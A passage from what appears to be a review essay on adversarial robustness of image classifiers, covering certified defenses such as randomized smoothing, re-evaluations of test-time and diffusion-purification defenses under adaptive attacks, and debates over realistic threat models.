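A related method limits how fast the scores can change. If the correct class leads by a margin m, and that lead can't shrink by more than L for each unit of distance the image moves, the answer can't change within a distance of m/L. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such networks, computing this certificate takes no more than one ordinary run of the model once L is known. It is hard to build an accurate network with a known L small enough to give useful distances.

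### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing leaves the network alone and certifies a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used these steps:

1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to 100 copies of the image, classify them all, and take the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
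3. From the count, compute p, a lower bound on the label's true probability that holds with 99.9 percent confidence.
4. If p is above one half, certify the label within an ℓ2 radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

If all the other labels are treated as a single rival class, the radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It gives the number of standard deviations above the mean that a value must lie to exceed a share p of the distribution. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

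Cohen and colleagues proved that, of all classifiers that pick the label with probability p around the original image, the worst has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's perturbation. A perturbation of length d lowers that classifier's probability of picking the label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower it from 90 to about 75 percent. A length of 0.64 can lower it to 50 percent, and the vote could then go to another label.

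The argument doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for networks of any size. It also gives the largest radius provable from p alone. But the sample size limits the radius the method can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the formula gives at most about 3.8σ. A larger σ raises that limit but makes the images harder to recognize, which lowers accuracy.

### What the dates and stated motives show

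The first certificates that people could use in training came before the study most closely tied to the adaptive-attack standard, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. That study appeared in February 2018. Wong and Kolter had first posted their paper in November 2017. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), who worked on the problem at the same time, posted *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* in January, with a certificate for networks with one hidden layer. By February, two of the ICLR 2018 defenses came with proofs.

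Certified defenses came after the first defenses had been broken. Raghunathan and colleagues wrote that they wanted to end the "arms race" between attackers and defenders. They cited two defenses that stronger attacks had defeated. One was defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities and which Carlini and Wagner had broken in 2016. The other was adversarial training against a one-step attack.

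Wong and Kolter gave much the same reason and called the situation "untenable". Their introduction also says that many ICLR defenses were broken before the review period ended. That sentence is from the June 2018 version, and they can't have written it the previous November. By February 2019, the 2018 study was part of the standard explanation for certified work. Cohen and colleagues, who posted their paper that month, described such work as a response to the failure of heuristic defenses and cited both the 2018 study and the 2017 study of detectors.

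All three introductions give broken defenses as the reason for seeking proofs, and none mentions reviewers or trouble with publishing. That omission is weak evidence, because few researchers would write in a paper that they had picked a topic to please reviewers. The dates are better evidence, because a reviewing norm that spread from 2018 can't explain papers from 2017. Adaptive attacks did help start certified research, but they did so by exposing weak defenses.

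Formal verification, the field that proves properties of software and hardware, was a second source of work on certified defenses. In 2017 several groups were already checking neural networks with SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) counts these checks among the earliest robustness certificates. The checks were exact but could take hours for one image, even on a network with a few hundred hidden units. Wong and Kolter cite this work at length, and their triangle had already appeared inside one of the solvers. People with this background had a reason to study neural networks regardless of how empirical defenses fared. Carlini also co-wrote one of the exact verification papers in 2017.

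Theorems also have their own appeal, although it is harder to say when that appeal began. Lecuyer and colleagues proved a guarantee for smoothing, Li and colleagues proved a stronger one, and Cohen and colleagues then proved the best possible one. Each paper was a clear advance over the last that no later attack could undo, an assurance that researchers proposing new empirical defenses did not have.

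The standard may have pushed some researchers toward certified defenses after 2018, because it made a convincing empirical paper harder to produce without making proofs any harder. If many moved for that reason, we would expect to find researchers who dropped empirical defenses for certified ones and did not return. The few author lists at hand show movement in both directions. Wong and Kolter, who had worked on certified defenses, went on to write the 2020 study of overfitting in adversarial training with Rice. Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many empirical defenses, helped develop a certified defense in 2022. These are only a few prominent researchers, and a proper test would follow many authors over several years.

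### How far certification has come

The first results covered small networks and simple images. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞, Raghunathan and colleagues could guarantee an error rate of no more than 35 percent, compared with the network's 4.2 percent error rate on unaltered digits. Wong and Kolter lowered that bound to 5.8 percent with a deeper network, but neither method could handle ImageNet.

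Randomized smoothing's largest gain came from models not built for robustness. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) added noise to an image, removed it with a publicly available diffusion model, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. As is usual in smoothing, they repeated this with many noisy copies of the image and took the majority vote. They ran the diffusion model for only one step because the full multi-step process made sharper pictures but added false details, and some of the results looked like a different object.

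| Images | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy, 2019 (Cohen and colleagues) | Certified accuracy, 2022 (Carlini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 22% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% |

Each figure uses the best of a few noise levels for that radius. The 2022 CIFAR-10 results come from a version whose classifier had some extra training on denoised images. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 67 to 82.8 percent.

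Part of the CIFAR-10 gain came from training the classifier on a much larger set of photographs. A version without outside data still reached 76.7 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25, compared with 71 percent for the best earlier smoothing method that also used none. The advantage disappeared at large radii. At a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet, a method with specially trained networks had already reached 23.4 percent.

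In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini called certified robustness on ImageNet the result that surprised him most. Later work has built on the same method. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) starts from the 2022 models and varies the noise from image to image, so that one system can do well at both small and large radii.

Methods that bound the output have scaled more unevenly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026) still tested its training method on a seven-layer network, while the leading adversarially trained models have dozens of layers. Networks with a built-in limit L have scaled better. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes them as the clear leaders on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞, and *LipNeXt* (2026) extends them to a billion parameters. But the usual ImageNet radius for such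 networks, and one of the two that *LipNeXt* tests, is 36/255 (about 0.14) in ℓ2, less than a third of the smallest ImageNet radius in the table.

Certification also kept alive some ideas that had done badly as empirical defenses. In 2018, adaptive attacks completely broke random resizing and partly broke Defense-GAN. Diffusion-denoised smoothing uses randomness, like random resizing, and a generative model that cleans the image, like Defense-GAN, but its designers can prove what the noise guarantees. Two other groups had proposed noise defenses much like smoothing in 2017 and 2018, without proofs. The demand for better evidence did not end research on this family of ideas, though it may have favored versions with provable guarantees.

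### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, an ICML paper, that certified defenses may currently offer more "security theater" than security. Their main objection is that a certificate guarantees only that the label will stay the same, whether or not it is correct. They imagine a classifier that gives every image the same label with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, smoothing would certify every image to a radius of about 0.34, even though nearly all the labels would be wrong. An image that an attacker has already altered can likewise receive a certificate for its wrong label.

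Published certified accuracies don't have this problem, because they count only correctly classified test images. The objection applies to a deployed system, which doesn't know the right answers. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) had already partly answered it in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*. Suppose an attacker moves an image x by at most ε to x′, and the system certifies that its label stays the same within ε of x′. Since x is within ε of x′, the system gives both the same label. The attack therefore hasn't changed the label, although the model may have been wrong about x to begin with.

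Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning for an attacker who stays within ε. They disagree with Mangal and colleagues mostly about whether real attackers stay within that limit and what users will assume when they hear the word "guarantee".

Current certified bounds are small, and a certificate for one kind of distance can cover very little of another. A color image for an ImageNet classifier typically has 150,528 numbers. If an attacker shifts all of them by the same small amount, the ℓ2 distance is about 388 times that amount. An ℓ2 certificate with radius 0.5 therefore covers such an attack only if each number shifts by no more than about a third of one brightness level on the 0–255 scale. On CIFAR-10, covering every attack at the benchmark's ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74, well beyond the radii in the table, so certified ℓ2 accuracies and ℓ∞ leaderboard scores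 are not directly comparable.

Mangal and colleagues defend small bounds as a minimal requirement for models in critical uses. They also point out that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person", so any proof needs a simpler substitute. Their argument gives good reason to reject a model that fails at a small radius, but weaker reason to trust one that passes, since rotating an image slightly can move it far outside the certified region.

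Another complaint is that certification by smoothing is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for one ImageNet image. The diffusion model processed 825 small images a second, so 100,000 noisy copies of an image take about two minutes. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers usually test smoothing on only 1 percent of ImageNet's validation images because it takes so long.

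Some of this computation can be avoided or sped up. A system can predict without certifying, which took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies. Cullen and colleagues themselves note that many processors can share the copies. Networks with a known L need no sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times faster than ordinary smoothing, by treating the network as linear near each image. Cohen and colleagues' proof doesn't need this approximation, so the faster certificate needs to be checked for the actual network before it is relied on.

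Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker by showing where adversarial examples can't be, and they recommend keeping the certificates from outsiders. Withholding them matters when the attacker has limited access, but a white-box attacker can compute them anyway. Even with the certificates, an attacker can't find an adversarial example inside a region where the proof holds.

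The program has to match the proof, however. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler et al. (2025) found that a published certifier by Leino and colleagues wrongly approved any input for which the model gave all classes the same score. An attacker who knew the model could use ordinary gradient descent to find inputs that scored zero for every class, which the program then certified at any ε. This adaptive attack on a certified defense worked because it exploited the code, not the theorem. Tobler et al. wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with tools that check a program against a formal statement of what it should do.

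## Randomized and test-time defenses under the standard

Some defenses clean the image, adjust the network or make random choices at prediction time, so an attacker can't simply follow the gradient of a fixed model. RobustBench excludes most of them, and they are harder to test than an adversarially trained network. If strict evaluation norms made the field lose good ideas, some of those ideas were probably defenses like these.

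### Defenses that act during prediction

Input purification alters the image before the classifier sees it. A typical purifier searches for a small correction δ that makes some auxiliary loss A as low as possible:

δ*(x) = the δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε_d that minimizes A(x + δ).

Here ε_d limits the size of the correction, and the system returns the classifier's prediction for x + δ*(x). One such method, AID-purifier, trains a second network to tell adversarial images from natural ones. In this method, A is the probability the second network assigns to the image being adversarial.

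Model adaptation changes the network instead of the image. One such defense corrects the network's internal signals for each new image to bring them closer to patterns learned from ordinary images. It is based on the assumption that an adversarial example disturbs these signals more with every layer.

Random transformation defenses make n copies of the image, apply a different random series of changes tᵢ to each (rotation, blurring, added noise and so on), and average the predictions:

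g(x) = (1/n) × the sum of σ(f(tᵢ(x))) over the n copies,

where σ turns the network's logits into probabilities.

To compute exact gradients through a purifier, an attacker has to differentiate through the whole search for δ*. The gradient can vanish or explode over many steps, and storing the intermediate results may take more memory than a graphics card has. Randomness adds noise to every gradient, so the attacker has to average many of them.

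Time is a further obstacle. One published purifier takes 176 times as long to run as the plain classifier. An attack with 100 steps and 20 random draws per step would run it 2,000 times for a single image, which takes as long as 352,000 ordinary predictions, before counting the gradients. Designers face the same problem when they test their own defenses, and many have settled for attacks that take less computation.

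### Nine test-time defenses re-tested

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine such defenses, two that adapt the model and seven that purify the input. They also measured each underlying classifier with the defense switched off.

| Defense | Reported accuracy | Re-measured | Static model alone | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
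| Neural ODE layer | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrections at each layer | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Counter-perturbation against all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Boosting the model's confidence | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Agreement between two altered copies | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| One-step repair | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
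| Comparison with other images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Score-based purifier (ADP) | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

All results are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, except the second row, which uses 2/255. Croce and colleagues got that row's 34.5 percent when they repeated the designers' test, which had originally given about 50 percent.

Five of the defenses were added to a model that was already robust, and none improved it. Four scored lower than the model alone. Some of those gaps are only one or two points, and several of the tests used 1,000 images, so the evidence that the defenses didn't help is stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

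Croce and colleagues say the other gains were minor and took a lot of computation. That is fair for three of the remaining four defenses, but ADP, which uses a generative model to remove noise from the image, raised accuracy from zero to 33.7 percent without any adversarial training. Its purification resisted the attack to some extent, though its accuracy remained far below that of the best adversarially trained models.

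The confidence-boosting defense could not have worked, because it changes the image to raise the classifier's confidence in the label it already predicts, without changing the prediction. Any apparent gain had to come from interfering with the attack. When Croce and colleagues used a black-box attack that relies only on the predicted label, the model's accuracy was 66.6 percent with or without the defense.

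Several designers had attacked the static model and then tested the full defense on the resulting images. This can overstate robustness for a reason that is easy to miss. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so if the static model is robust, most of the "attacked" images are unaltered. The neural ODE layer had 60.9 percent accuracy on images transferred this way. When Croce and colleagues used Auto-PGD and kept its best attempt for every image, even when the attack had failed on the static model, accuracy fell to 52.2 percent.

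The paper that introduced the layer-by-layer corrections had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because the gradients were too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues approximated the gradients by treating the corrections as fixed during each backward pass. Adding this approximation to the paper's own 20-step attack cut accuracy from 34.5 to 9.5 percent, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 5.6 percent.

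Six of the nine defenses had appeared at leading conferences, in papers dated 2020 to 2022. Reviewers were evidently still willing to accept new test-time defenses, including one whose designers had declined to run an adaptive attack. Anyone who claims that the standard stifled this kind of work has to explain those acceptances.

Researchers also responded to the criticism with different designs. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, cite the high cost and weak results that Croce and colleagues had found, and propose a method that adds no time to a prediction. It looks at the features in the network's last hidden layer and finds the main directions in which they vary across the training images. For class c, each direction uᵢ gets the score

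s_c(uᵢ) = λᵢ (β_c · uᵢ)²,

where λᵢ measures how much the features vary along uᵢ and β_c holds the class's weights in the final layer. The method keeps the highest-scoring directions and removes the rest from those weights.

Singh and colleagues report consistent gains under adaptive and transferred attacks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and two other datasets. They call their method a test-time defense, but the finished model is a fixed network with an altered last layer, so an attacker can compute its gradient in the usual way. Because the model does nothing new at test time, it avoids the main difficulty of evaluating test-time defenses.

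### A barrage of random transformations

In 2019, Raff and colleagues introduced Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies randomly selected image changes in random order. They claimed robust accuracy on ImageNet 24 times that of adversarial training. The ratio was so large partly because the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy was so low. It can have been at most about 4 percent, since BaRT's accuracy can't exceed 100 percent.

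Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT with help from its designers, who could not release the code. The researchers tested the rebuilt model on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at ε = 16/255. Raff and colleagues had used BPDA, training a small network to imitate each transformation so that they could take its gradient. Against the same attack, the rebuilt model kept 52.3 percent accuracy.

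Most of the transformations had usable gradients. When Sitawarin and colleagues used those gradients and kept BPDA only for the other transformations, accuracy fell to 25.2 percent. Even an attack that treated every transformation as if it left the image unchanged worked better than the original attack, reducing accuracy to 36.5 percent.

The imitation networks copied the transformations poorly. Each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 pixels away, while a random crop can move part of a 224-pixel image much further. The designers had also trained the networks on untouched images, but during an attack the networks received images that other transformations had already changed, and errors accumulated from one network to the next.

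Sitawarin and colleagues next tried to give the idea its best chance. They kept only transformations with usable gradients and ran an automated search for the most robust settings. Then they worked on the attack, concentrating on the noise in its gradients. For a simple class of problems, the error after T attack steps shrinks roughly as

1/T + s/√T,

where s is the spread of the gradients from one random draw to the next. When the second term dominates, halving the error takes four times as many steps, so an attacker gains a lot by reducing s.

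They reduced it by averaging the logits over the random copies before computing a margin loss, whereas ordinary EOT averages the losses computed for each copy. They also gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and used momentum, which carries information from earlier steps into the next.

| Attack | Imagenette, ε = 16/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
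| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| PGD with EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| The new attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

On Imagenette, a model trained with standard adversarial training kept 37.1 percent accuracy under attack, and one trained with TRADES kept 33.2 percent. A defense with 71 percent would have been a major advance over either, but one with 6 percent is close to useless. On CIFAR-10, the random transformations provided some robustness, but much less than the 45 to 47 percent from adversarial training.

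Sitawarin and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the randomized model, which raised it to 41.3 percent on CIFAR-10 but only to 8.7 percent on Imagenette. They trained against 50 attack steps, while their attack needed more than 1,000 to approach its full strength, because training with that many took too much computation. They therefore couldn't rule out that a randomized model trained against a strong attack would do better.

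AutoAttack did badly here because it stops attacking an image as soon as the model misclassifies it, and a random model may misclassify an image by chance. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) gives a more extreme example, building random ensembles from networks that mask their gradients. On CIFAR-10, one such ensemble kept 90.8 percent accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2 percent under an adaptive attack. If RobustBench had accepted random models and relied on AutoAttack alone, this ensemble would have beaten the current leader by 17 points.

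### Diffusion purification

The purifiers that have held up best use diffusion models. In 2022 Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, which adds noise to an image in many small steps and then removes it with a diffusion model. Each noising step is

xₜ = √(1 − bₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √bₜ · z,

where z is fresh random noise and bₜ sets its amount. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's perturbation before the diffusion model rebuilds a natural-looking picture. With too little noise the perturbation survives, and with too much the model may rebuild a different object.

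Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against adaptive attacks, computing gradients through the whole purification process with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a differential equation backward. DiffPure kept 70.64 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, more than any adversarially trained model on RobustBench at the time.

The adjoint method gives exact gradients in theory, but in practice their accuracy depends on the numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead differentiated directly through a shorter version of the defense, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and then tested the resulting images on the full defense.

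| Purifier | Earlier method | Accuracy under it | Accuracy under direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.2% | 0.0% |

DISCO is a purifier that does not use diffusion. The figure for ADP almost exactly matches the 33.7 percent that Croce and colleagues measured with a different attack, which makes it more likely that the remaining robustness is real.

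BPDA, as usually applied to purifiers, assumes that purification barely changes the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers violate this assumption by making substantial, structured changes even to unattacked images. Simple blurring and JPEG compression keep images much closer to the original. The study also found that purifiers rarely restore what the attacker changed, and more often smooth the perturbation or change its direction.

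Weak attacks had also misled the designers about how to build a purifier. GDMP steers its output to stay similar to the input image so that cleaning doesn't destroy the content. Under BPDA, this guidance barely changed accuracy, which was 75.6 percent with it and 75.2 percent without it. Under the stronger attack, accuracy was 24.1 percent with guidance and 38.4 percent without it. Another form of guidance reduced it to 6.9 percent. Staying close to an adversarial image apparently preserves some of the attack.

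Lee and Kim used what they had learned to design their own purifier. It cleans the image eight times, adding little noise at first and more later, and averages ten runs. On CIFAR-10 it kept 55.8 percent accuracy, nine points more than DiffPure with the same classifier, but comparable adversarially trained models kept 61 to 63 percent. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, it reached 42.2 percent, compared with 39.1 for the best adversarially trained model they tested, and was also seven points more accurate on unaltered images.

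The ImageNet result is one of the better arguments for continuing to study test-time defenses. It needs confirmation because the attack ran for only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10, and a purifier is harder to attack in 20 steps than an ordinary network.

Two 2024 papers measured DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 again. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* computed the exact gradient by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, and found 55.96 percent. *ADBM*, which proposes a successor to DiffPure, used the same memory-saving method with many attack steps and random draws, and found 45.83 percent. It describes this evaluation as computationally demanding but worthwhile to avoid a false sense of security.

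These later figures are also only upper bounds. According to *FlowPure* (2025), the strongest attack on diffusion purifiers by then was DiffHammer, which searches for the random paths through the purifier that are easiest to exploit. DiffPure's true robust accuracy may therefore be well below the mid-forties.

Research on purification has continued despite these results. *NADD* (2026) proposes a diffusion purifier that uses more noise than its predecessors and corrects for the damage the noise does to the image. Careless testing has also continued. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of purifiers based on image compression, describes an improved defense whose designers tested it only against the attack that had broken the previous one.

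### The case for defenses that change

In 2019 Ian Goodfellow urged researchers to explore dynamic models, which change every time they run. An attacker who finds an input that a fixed model gets wrong can reuse it indefinitely, and training the model to be more robust does not prevent this unless it removes every mistake. A model that keeps changing might not get the same input wrong again.

Randomness can also help the attacker. Suppose a randomized model classifies a given adversarial image correctly 90 percent of the time, with fresh random choices on each attempt. The chance that it is right ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. This helps an attacker who needs only one success, but not one who needs the same image to work reliably. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in an evaluation.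 Sitawarin and colleagues chose average accuracy over ten runs, but acknowledged that counting a single error as a failure might be more realistic in some settings.

Adaptive attacks are harder to define for transductive defenses, which learn from the incoming test images, sometimes by training on them along with the original training data. An adaptive attacker is supposed to act after the defense is complete, but a transductive defense isn't complete until the attacker's images arrive. The defender moves last if the attacker is allowed to know only the training procedure. If the attacker is also allowed to see the retrained model and send new images, the defender can retrain again, and this can repeat indefinitely.

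The existing rules are probably best read as letting the attacker know the procedure but not the random numbers it will draw, as with other randomized defenses. The attacker can then simulate the retraining in advance and look for images that still fool the model afterward. A defender could still object that this assumes more control than a real attacker has, since a real attacker may control only a few of the images in a batch.

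One of the nine defenses that Croce and colleagues tested raised a similar problem on a smaller scale. It compares each image with others, and its published code took the comparison images from the same batch, which the attacker could alter. To check whether this made the test unfair, Croce and colleagues built a version that kept the comparison images out of the attacker's reach. Against attacks built on the static model, that version still did no better than the static model alone, so this defense failed under either definition of the attacker.

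Croce and colleagues nevertheless supported further research. Although two of them had helped create RobustBench, they wrote that its restrictions "may unnecessarily limit the development of robust models". They also wrote that their own results "do not challenge the whole idea" of test-time defense, and suggested that a defense's extra computation could become an advantage if it increased the attacker's computation even more. But current rules give no credit for slowing an attacker down, so such a defense would need a threat model that limits the attacker's computing time.

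### When the attack was wrong

The clearest sign that the standard had done harm would be a defense that attackers declared broken but whose original claim later held up. "Ensemble everything everywhere", the multi-resolution defense by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, briefly looked like such a case.

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) presented unusual evidence for its defense. Attacks on the model produce changes that people can interpret, whereas attacks on ordinary networks usually produce what looks like meaningless noise. An attack that starts from a plain grey square, for example, produces a recognizable picture of the target class. The first evaluation by Zhang and colleagues, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), acknowledged that this evidence was perhaps more convincing than the defense's success against standard attacks, but reported accuracy near zero.

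Fort (2025) explains the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round limited its changes to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change could therefore reach 8n/255 after n rounds, or 160/255 after 20. Fort measured about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. He examined the code after he failed to reproduce the attack, and the attackers acknowledged the mistake within days.

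The correction restored only a little of the defense's claimed robustness. The repaired attack still reduced accuracy to 11 percent on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, it reduced accuracy to 14 percent, compared with 48 percent under AutoAttack. Fort reported a preliminary figure of more than 20 percent on CIFAR-100, which doesn't conflict with this result because he used a larger version of the defense than the demonstration model Zhang and colleagues had tested.

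Fort also questioned whether all the successful attacks should count against the model. At a lecture, he showed two images that had fooled it, a house it called a road and a sea it called a mountain. Most of the audience, given a short list of classes, agreed with the model. Two images and a short list of options are weak evidence, but Bartoldson and colleagues had found something similar in more than a quarter of their own model's errors. If the same share applied to this defense on CIFAR-10, leaving out those images would raise its accuracy from 11 to about 15 percent.

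## The dispute over which attackers a defense must withstand

Fort's objection was about which altered images should count as mistakes, but researchers also disagree about which attackers a defense should have to withstand. The adaptive-attack standard lets designers choose their threat model and requires only that they state it and seriously attack their defense within it. A stricter demand is that they choose the hardest threat model available, in which the attacker knows everything about the system.

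Write R(T) for the accuracy that remains under the best attack that threat model T allows. If another threat model T′ lets the attacker do everything in T and more, then

R(T′) ≤ R(T),

and the gap can be enormous. PubDef, a 2023 defense described below, kept 88.6 percent accuracy against the attackers its designers had in mind and 0 percent against an attacker who had its weights. The second figure doesn't refute the first.

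In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues held attackers to the limits stated by a defense's designers. They added that evaluation should depend on the purpose of the research. Testing a spam detector whose attackers can't inspect the model is very different from measuring the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision system. But they explained only how to run white-box evaluations, on the grounds that a defense that passes one also resists attackers who know less. Researchers with narrower defenses could therefore state a restricted threat model, but they got little advice on testing it.

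The worst case can be worth studying even if no such attacker exists. Suppose a system fails on one random input in a billion. The chance that a million random tests reveal the failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1 percent.

Someone who deliberately searches for a failure may find it quickly. If a fully informed attacker searches hard and finds none, that is good evidence that the defense won't fail by chance either. This is a reason to do some white-box research, but not to require it for every defense.

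### Whether reviewers demanded the worst case

In his 2020 post, Carlini called scope his biggest concern about how conferences accepted defense papers. He thought reviewers wanted strong results under every threat model, and that any paper claiming such results was "just incorrect and broken". If he was right on both points, reviewers were favoring papers that made false claims. He wanted conferences to accept more papers that did something incremental well, because he thought waiting for one paper to solve the whole problem wouldn't work.

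Carlini knew the field as well as anyone, but he gave no examples or numbers, and his statement that good papers with restricted threat models never got accepted was too strong. ICLR had accepted a defense in 2018 that claimed robustness only against black-box attacks. NeurIPS published two defenses against transfer attacks, DVERGE in 2020 and TRS in 2021. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on one model and hopes they also fool another. Still, nobody seems to know how many good papers with restricted threat models were rejected.

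*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also noted this narrowing of the literature. It described a "standard" threat model and found it unclear how this applied to deployed systems. This is better evidence of what researchers studied than of what reviewers rejected, since researchers may have used the standard model simply to compare their results with earlier ones.

A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, a self-described security expert, wanted more precise threat models rather than harder ones. The reviewer complained that the paper didn't make clear which attacker each of the thirteen defenses assumed. The reviewer found the label "white-box" insufficient and wanted to know exactly what the attacker could obtain: training data, gradients, class scores, or only the final label. An attack that needs less is a stronger result, and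 readers can't judge its strength if the paper doesn't specify what it needs.

The same reviewer considered the paper important because it showed how poor the accepted defenses were. A person can evidently want both strict adaptive attacks and precise, varied threat models, and wanting both is common in security.

### Who attacks real systems

Justin Gilmer and colleagues had already criticized the usual threat model in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They argued that defense papers mostly studied toy games unrelated to any specific security problem. A spammer, for instance, needs a message that gets past the filter and still sells something, but has no reason to keep it within ε of an earlier message. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both this paper and the 2019 guidelines, which cite it.

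The standard threat model probably gives attackers too much knowledge and too little freedom to change the input. A realistic model would correct both and might be harder to defend against, so this criticism doesn't simply favor easier tests.

Carlini made the case for realism in two talks. In *Adversarial attacks that matter* (2021), he rated earlier attacks on whether they had new ideas, a real target and a realistic threat model. Most had new ideas but lacked a real target, a realistic threat model, or both. He suggested studying content filters, ad blockers and malware detectors. Attackers of a malware detector can hardly query it, don't know what features it uses, and don't care about ℓp distances. He also said he cared less about whether a defense was robust than about whether the field learned something new from it.

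In his 2022 talk, Carlini separated general robustness, robustness against the worst case, and robustness against practical attacks. One slide read, "Who even is the adversary here?" He thought the field still had a chance at the last of these and called for more work on practical systems, both attacks and defenses. One of his examples was a 2019 defense that labels a user "evil" after a suspicious series of queries. He said he didn't believe it worked, so he presumably valued the problem it addressed.

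The most direct evidence about real attackers comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient computation. They also obtained data from a security company's deployed phishing website detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers closely examined a few of the others and found decades-old tricks.

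That sample has a gap, though, because the company's experts reviewed only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. If an attacker had used gradients well enough to get a page classified as harmless with high confidence, that page wouldn't have been in the sample.

A 2021 phishing contest also suggested that attackers can succeed without gradients. Entrants had to get past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first. Counting queries, as research papers usually do, doesn't measure the human time an attack takes.

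Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want researchers to build threat models around cost. They argue that defenses that work only against attackers with limited knowledge still have value, because such attackers are more common. This directly opposes the demand for white-box robustness. It conflicts less than it seems to with the 2018 rule that a threat model may not limit the attacker's computing time. A company can limit how often someone queries its model but can't control how long an attacker runs their own computer, so a query limit is easier to believe than a limit on computing time.

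None of this shows that attackers never compute gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues ended their presentation of the paper with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Attackers who succeed undetected don't appear in incident databases, and attackers who use simple tricks today might turn to gradients once those tricks stop working.

An attacker can also do much the same thing without gradients, which mostly help in choosing where to look first. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. A defense that works only by disrupting gradients might not hinder this attacker at all.

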